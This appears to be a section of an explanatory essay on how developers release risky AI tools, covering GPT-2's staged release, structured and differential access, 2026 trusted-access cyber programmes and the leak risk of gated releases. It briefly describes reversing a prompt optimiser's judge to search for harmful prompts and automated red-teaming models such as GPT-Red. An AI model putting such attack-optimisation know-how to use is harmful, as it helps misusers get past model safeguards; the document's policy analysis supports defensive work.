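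OpenAI also watched public forums where people organise disinformation and abuse. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2 and a few explicit plans, but no sign that anyone had written code to carry them out. The people involved showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues think press coverage of the announcement had prompted the discussion, so OpenAI's warning may have attracted some of the interest OpenAI was worried about.

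This monitoring mostly covered the least skilled people. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not easily observe governments or sophisticated criminals, and it knew that several governments had experimented with the model. The lack of visible misuse may mean that the delay prevented harm, or that GPT-2 was never very useful to misusers. Nobody can tell which, because there was no immediate release of the full model to compare against.

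Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger and of shutting out academics who could have studied the model. Before the nine-month delay ended, a student in Munich had rebuilt GPT-2, though he decided not to publish his version after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. By November, OpenAI accepted that secrecy would no longer work, because motivated people could reproduce the results.

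Another weakness of OpenAI's staged release was that a small version of GPT-2 was worse at everything, including legitimate uses. A team that first published a weakened prompt optimiser, limited to five search rounds for example, would have the same problem, and users of open code could delete the limit.

OpenAI chose its own research partners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large AI models, suggests that a neutral "staged release board" should choose them instead.

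*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* gives a practical reason for this: auditors who depend on the company for early access may worry about losing it if they publish unflattering results.

### From withholding information to controlling use

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that includes companies and universities, cited GPT-2 as one of the pilots behind its advice on responsible publication. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations, two for each of three groups:

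- Researchers should state what is new in their work, what it is for, how much computing power it used and what might follow from it. They should also make such discussion a normal part of research.
- Research leaders should review possible consequences early in a project and praise staff who identify harmful ones.
- Conferences and journals should consider consequences in peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers.

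The advice covers blog posts and open-source code as well as papers, so it applies to an optimiser even if its makers never submit it to a conference. Early review would probably help them most, because a team that recognises at the start that its judge is the risky part can keep the judge separate from the search code, which is harder to do the week before publication. The advice doesn't cover whether the team should publish.

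In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argues that developers should think less about which information to publish and more about how people may use the system. He gives the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that often produced offensive replies. Microsoft's researchers published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. This did nothing to separate good uses from bad ones, because the model was useless without a substitute for that code, and anyone who found one online had the whole chatbot, including the offensive replies.

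Structured access means letting people use a system without giving them enough information to recreate it. It needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what. When OpenAI offered GPT-3 through a hosted service, it allowed customers to extract keywords, banned spam, and judged sensitive uses such as social media posts case by case. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from bypassing those rules by altering the system or building their own.

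A guarded platform gives people structured access to a prompt optimiser. It can have strong controls on how people use the optimiser but only weak controls on whether they can reproduce it. As Shevlane points out, outsiders who can easily reproduce a system can share it without the developer's rules.

Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's report on GPT-2, later moved to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Her paper *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six options, from complete secrecy to complete openness. The paper is about generative models, but tools for optimising and testing prompts are already released across the same range.

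| Option | What outsiders get | Example among prompt tools |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | No access | GPT-Red |
| Gradual or staged | More over time | 0DIN's attack probes |
| Hosted | A simple interface on the maker's servers | Anthropic's prompt improver |
| Cloud or API | A service that their own programs can call | Promptfoo's hosted tests |
| Downloadable | A copy to run, with some components missing | Promptfoo's on-premise edition |
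| Fully open | Every component | GEPA |

Developers can also restrict the hosted, cloud and downloadable options to approved users. Solaiman found that developers published most language models openly until GPT-2, after which large companies became more closed. GPT-2 may not have caused the change, since models were also becoming more powerful and valuable.

Permission to use a system doesn't guarantee that people can use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) divides practical access into resources, technical usability and usefulness for the task. Anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but the processors needed to run even a compressed version cost at least $200,000 at early 2025 prices. A prompt optimiser that calls hosted models needs little hardware or money, so the main barrier is skill.

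Solaiman and colleagues note that an easy interface lets experts in other fields use AI without programming, and lets unskilled misusers do the same. The makers of an optimiser could therefore publish the code while keeping a polished application on their own servers. Programmers would lose little, but a teacher or nurse who wanted the open version would need technical help.

### Differential access

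Differential access starts from the gap between attackers and defenders and tries to widen it in the defenders' favour, whereas most release schemes start from the harm a misuser could do. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) write in *Beyond Glasswing* that they coined the term in a May 2025 report, which set out three approaches for AI models with hacking skills.

| Approach | When it suits | What the developer does | Main drawback |
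|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk abilities | Releases the model widely, sometimes openly, and helps defenders adopt it | Little oversight of misuse |
| Manage access | Medium-risk abilities | Gives different groups different levels of access | Complex to run; may favour rich organisations |
| Deny by default | The highest-risk abilities, such as those of a state's hackers | Admits a few carefully vetted defenders | Most defenders go without |

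To choose between them, the developer first rates the model in several areas of computer security, from 0 for no skill to 6 for the skill of a well-resourced state, and uses the highest score as the overall rating. The developer then decides what the release should achieve, such as fewer flaws in widely used free software, and looks for defenders who could achieve it. It considers how securely they would handle the model and how many other people depend on them. A company that makes a phone operating system does well on both. A small water utility matters a great deal to its customers but may have nobody who can run the model safely.

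Even the strictest approach gives defenders priority. Denying them access may leave them exposed to an attacker who steals the model or builds a similar one. If the model is too dangerous to share, its owner can run it for them, for example by using it to attack a hospital's network with permission and reporting the weaknesses.

A prompt optimiser is hard to rate on this scale because it has no hacking skill of its own. The developer would have to test a model with ordinary prompts and then with optimised ones to see whether the rating rises. If a new optimiser raised it from 2 to 3 and DSPy's public optimisers did the same, promoting access would make sense, since attackers would gain little and small defenders could gain a lot. GPT-Red belongs closer to denial by default. OpenAI's test of Andon Labs' vending-machine agent is an example of how the defenders-first rule could work. Under that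 rule, OpenAI would offer such tests regularly, starting with the agents that most people depend on.

Like coordinated disclosure, the scheme is less helpful against scam messages, because most of the people who need protecting have no system to patch.

### Trusted access in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic now run several programmes that give defenders models with fewer restrictions. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. In April it added levels for people willing to provide more proof that they were defenders. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*, reports that the company was expanding the programme from a limited group to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users at the highest levels could use GPT-5.4-Cyber,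 which OpenAI had trained to refuse fewer security tasks. OpenAI also gave this model to the US and UK governments' AI testing bodies to evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

OpenAI later launched Daybreak, which has two levels. Daybreak Blue supports common defensive work with OpenAI's main models, and Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive work. Approved organisations still face some limits. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI trained one of the specialised models, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to block particularly risky requests, such as searching for weak points in live systems.

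Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is free and open to applications. It began with a single level of access, but Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes a newer version with three levels, starting with Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Security staff don't need approval to review code or fix known flaws, but they may need it to test whether an exploit works or to break into a system with the owner's permission.

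Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview early as part of Project Glasswing, whose partners include Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. The 2025 report on differential access had recommended this kind of recipient because so many other organisations use their software.

| Programme | Who can take part | What they must provide | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Cyber | Individuals and company teams | Proof of identity, and more evidence for higher levels | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams planned in April 2026 |
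| Daybreak | Verified defenders; approved organisations for Red | Stronger verification for more capable tools | 2,000 organisations and workspaces in September 2026 |
| Cyber Verification Program | Organisations with API or Enterprise accounts at any level; individuals at the Defense level only | Identity details, a description of their work and a commitment to security controls | Not stated in Anthropic's guide |
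| Project Glasswing | Organisations that Anthropic chose | Not applicable | A small group |

The figures don't include how many applicants the companies turned away or how many approved users misused a model, so they are weak evidence of how well the checks work. But the levels do ease one problem with a yes-or-no check, because an independent researcher who can't provide enough proof to use the most dangerous tools can still get the Defense level from Anthropic.

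Applicants may have to give up some privacy to get approval. An earlier version of Anthropic's programme required customers to let the company retain their data, and customers whose data was not normally stored had to set up a separate workspace. The hospital in the earlier example could not meet that requirement if the law forbade it to share patients' notes.

### Access without the staff to use it

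Ee and Kraprayoon welcome these programmes but argue that access to a model is not enough to protect an organisation with weak defences. A hospital or port may have old equipment, few security staff and no safe way to test a fix without interrupting its work. Security companies have little incentive to build products for such customers. Ee and Kraprayoon propose that governments help choose which defenders to support first, fund the work of turning models into usable tools, and send engineers to install them. They also say that restricted access makes developers' claims harder to verify and divides organisations into those with access and those without.

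They see restricted access as a way to buy time, and they estimate that open-weight models lag the best models by about eight months. If a hospital needs a year to hire and train someone, attackers could have a comparable model four months before the hospital can use its own.

Some security specialists doubt that faster searching solves the main problem. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of SpecterOps, told CyberScoop that most organisations still struggle to see how an intruder could move from a first foothold to their critical systems.

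OpenAI's figures also suggest that finding flaws is only part of the work. According to *Daybreak*, a related project had reviewed 65 open-source programs and reported 1,885 possible flaws. It had produced 661 fixes, and maintainers had accepted 458, about one for every four reported flaws. Some reports may be duplicates or mistakes, and some fixes may still be awaiting a decision, so the gap isn't all due to a lack of staff.

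In September 2026, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical help. Water utilities, electricity operators, local governments and community banks are due to be among the first recipients. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) acknowledges that access is useful only to defenders with enough training and support. It announces a pilot to train public-sector and water-system staff, along with more than 35 products and services from partners. This responds to much of the criticism, but the $1 billion is only what OpenAI plans to provide, and it will take longer to learn whether the utilities become safer.

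The makers of a prompt optimiser should expect the same difficulty. A small charity can download GEPA today, but it may have nobody who can write a judge or assemble examples. A tested defensive prompt with clear instructions might help it more than the search code.

### Two cases from biology

In 2022, Urbina and colleagues described how they had made a drug-design tool generate toxic molecules by rewarding toxicity, which the tool normally penalised. A user could reverse a prompt optimiser's judge in much the same way. The researchers decided on their own to publish an account of the experiment but withhold the molecules. They recognised that erasing the molecules would not erase the knowledge of how to generate them again. For published models in general, they recommended hosted access, with code and data available on request.

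Their choice would also work well for a prompt optimiser. The list of molecules corresponds to a set of optimised prompts ready to use, and the account of the experiment corresponds to a paper. A reader of the paper learns that the reversal works but still has to find a tool, run it and check the results.

Wittmann and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in 2025, after studying whether the software that DNA companies use to screen orders would recognise dangerous proteins that AI tools had redesigned. They published their findings but placed the sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent organisation. Scientists who want the material apply to IBBIS, which vets them before deciding.

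This arrangement keeps the authors from favouring their friends or refusing their critics, and it can continue after the authors move to other work. It also spares them the cost of vetting, though somebody has to pay IBBIS for it. It depends on an outside body with the right expertise, and prompt optimisation has no obvious equivalent. The UK AI Security Institute has the expertise, but foreign researchers might hesitate to apply to a government body.

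Shevlane describes how DNA companies keep the printing machine, check each order and send the customer only the DNA. A guarded prompt platform works the same way, and both lose control of the product once they deliver it. As DNA printers become more common, some scientists want manufacturers to build locks into them. Such locks could work for a machine that is difficult to alter, but not for open code.

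### Who should decide?

In the AI programmes, the company that sells the model also decides who may use it. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found no commonly adopted standard for releasing powerful open-weight models. One company can publish a model with little testing even if another would consider it too dangerous to release.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, set the levels of access. They acknowledge that developers can act faster, and that thresholds written into law tend to be slow and crude. Their proposal comes from a small foundation, and nobody has tried it. It would be hard to apply to a prompt optimiser, because the levels depend partly on what a system can do, and an optimiser's abilities depend on the models it works with.

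Shevlane disagrees with people who see open release as more democratic because nobody has to decide who gets access. Publishing a tool lets each person use it as they like, but it gives nobody a say in how others use it. He thinks public rules for hosted access would share that power more widely. This argument is persuasive only if such rules exist, and at present users of a hosted tool mostly have to accept the company's rules.

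### Leaks from restricted releases

As with Cobalt Strike, restricted releases of AI models can fail once recipients have their own copies. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the parameters. Solaiman reports that the parameters leaked 12 days after the hosted release began. In 2023, Meta shared its language model LLaMA with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the parameters on a public forum.

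Solaiman therefore considers gated downloads unreliable, though she thinks they still create a barrier. Approved users can pass on files or passwords, and the developer can't watch them all. The risk rises quickly with the number of recipients. If each of *n* recipients independently has a chance *q* of leaking the material, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the material, the chance of at least one leak is 4% with four recipients, the number of research partners OpenAI had for GPT-2. It rises to 18% with 20 recipients and 63% with 100. A gated release can therefore protect a small set of dangerous prompts that a few developers need, but it is unlikely to keep an optimiser secret once hundreds of companies have it.

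Hosted access avoids this risk. OpenAI could approve 2,000 organisations and workspaces for Daybreak without giving any of them the model's parameters. Someone could still steal an approved account, but OpenAI could close it.

A leaked optimiser or prompt would also be easier to use than a very large leaked model, which needs expensive hardware to run.

### Rebuilding a model and rebuilding an optimiser

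These programmes give defenders useful time because frontier models are very expensive to build. Most prompt optimisers are not very expensive to build, and students rebuilt even GPT-2 within nine months. Delaying an optimiser's code for that long would mostly hold back honest users who prefer a supported tool.

Staging can still work for a hosted optimiser if the makers release the objectives in stages. They could start with a fixed set, such as matching correct answers, and let customers write their own judges once the makers have learned what misuse looks like. Customers could not remove this limit, as they could if the code were published.

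GPT-Red cost far more to train than a basic optimiser costs to write, so trusted access would suit it better. OpenAI already vets organisations for Daybreak Red and could use a similar process to let other developers test their models against GPT-Red on OpenAI's servers. Those developers could then train their models to resist the attacks it finds, and OpenAI would keep GPT-Red's parameters private.
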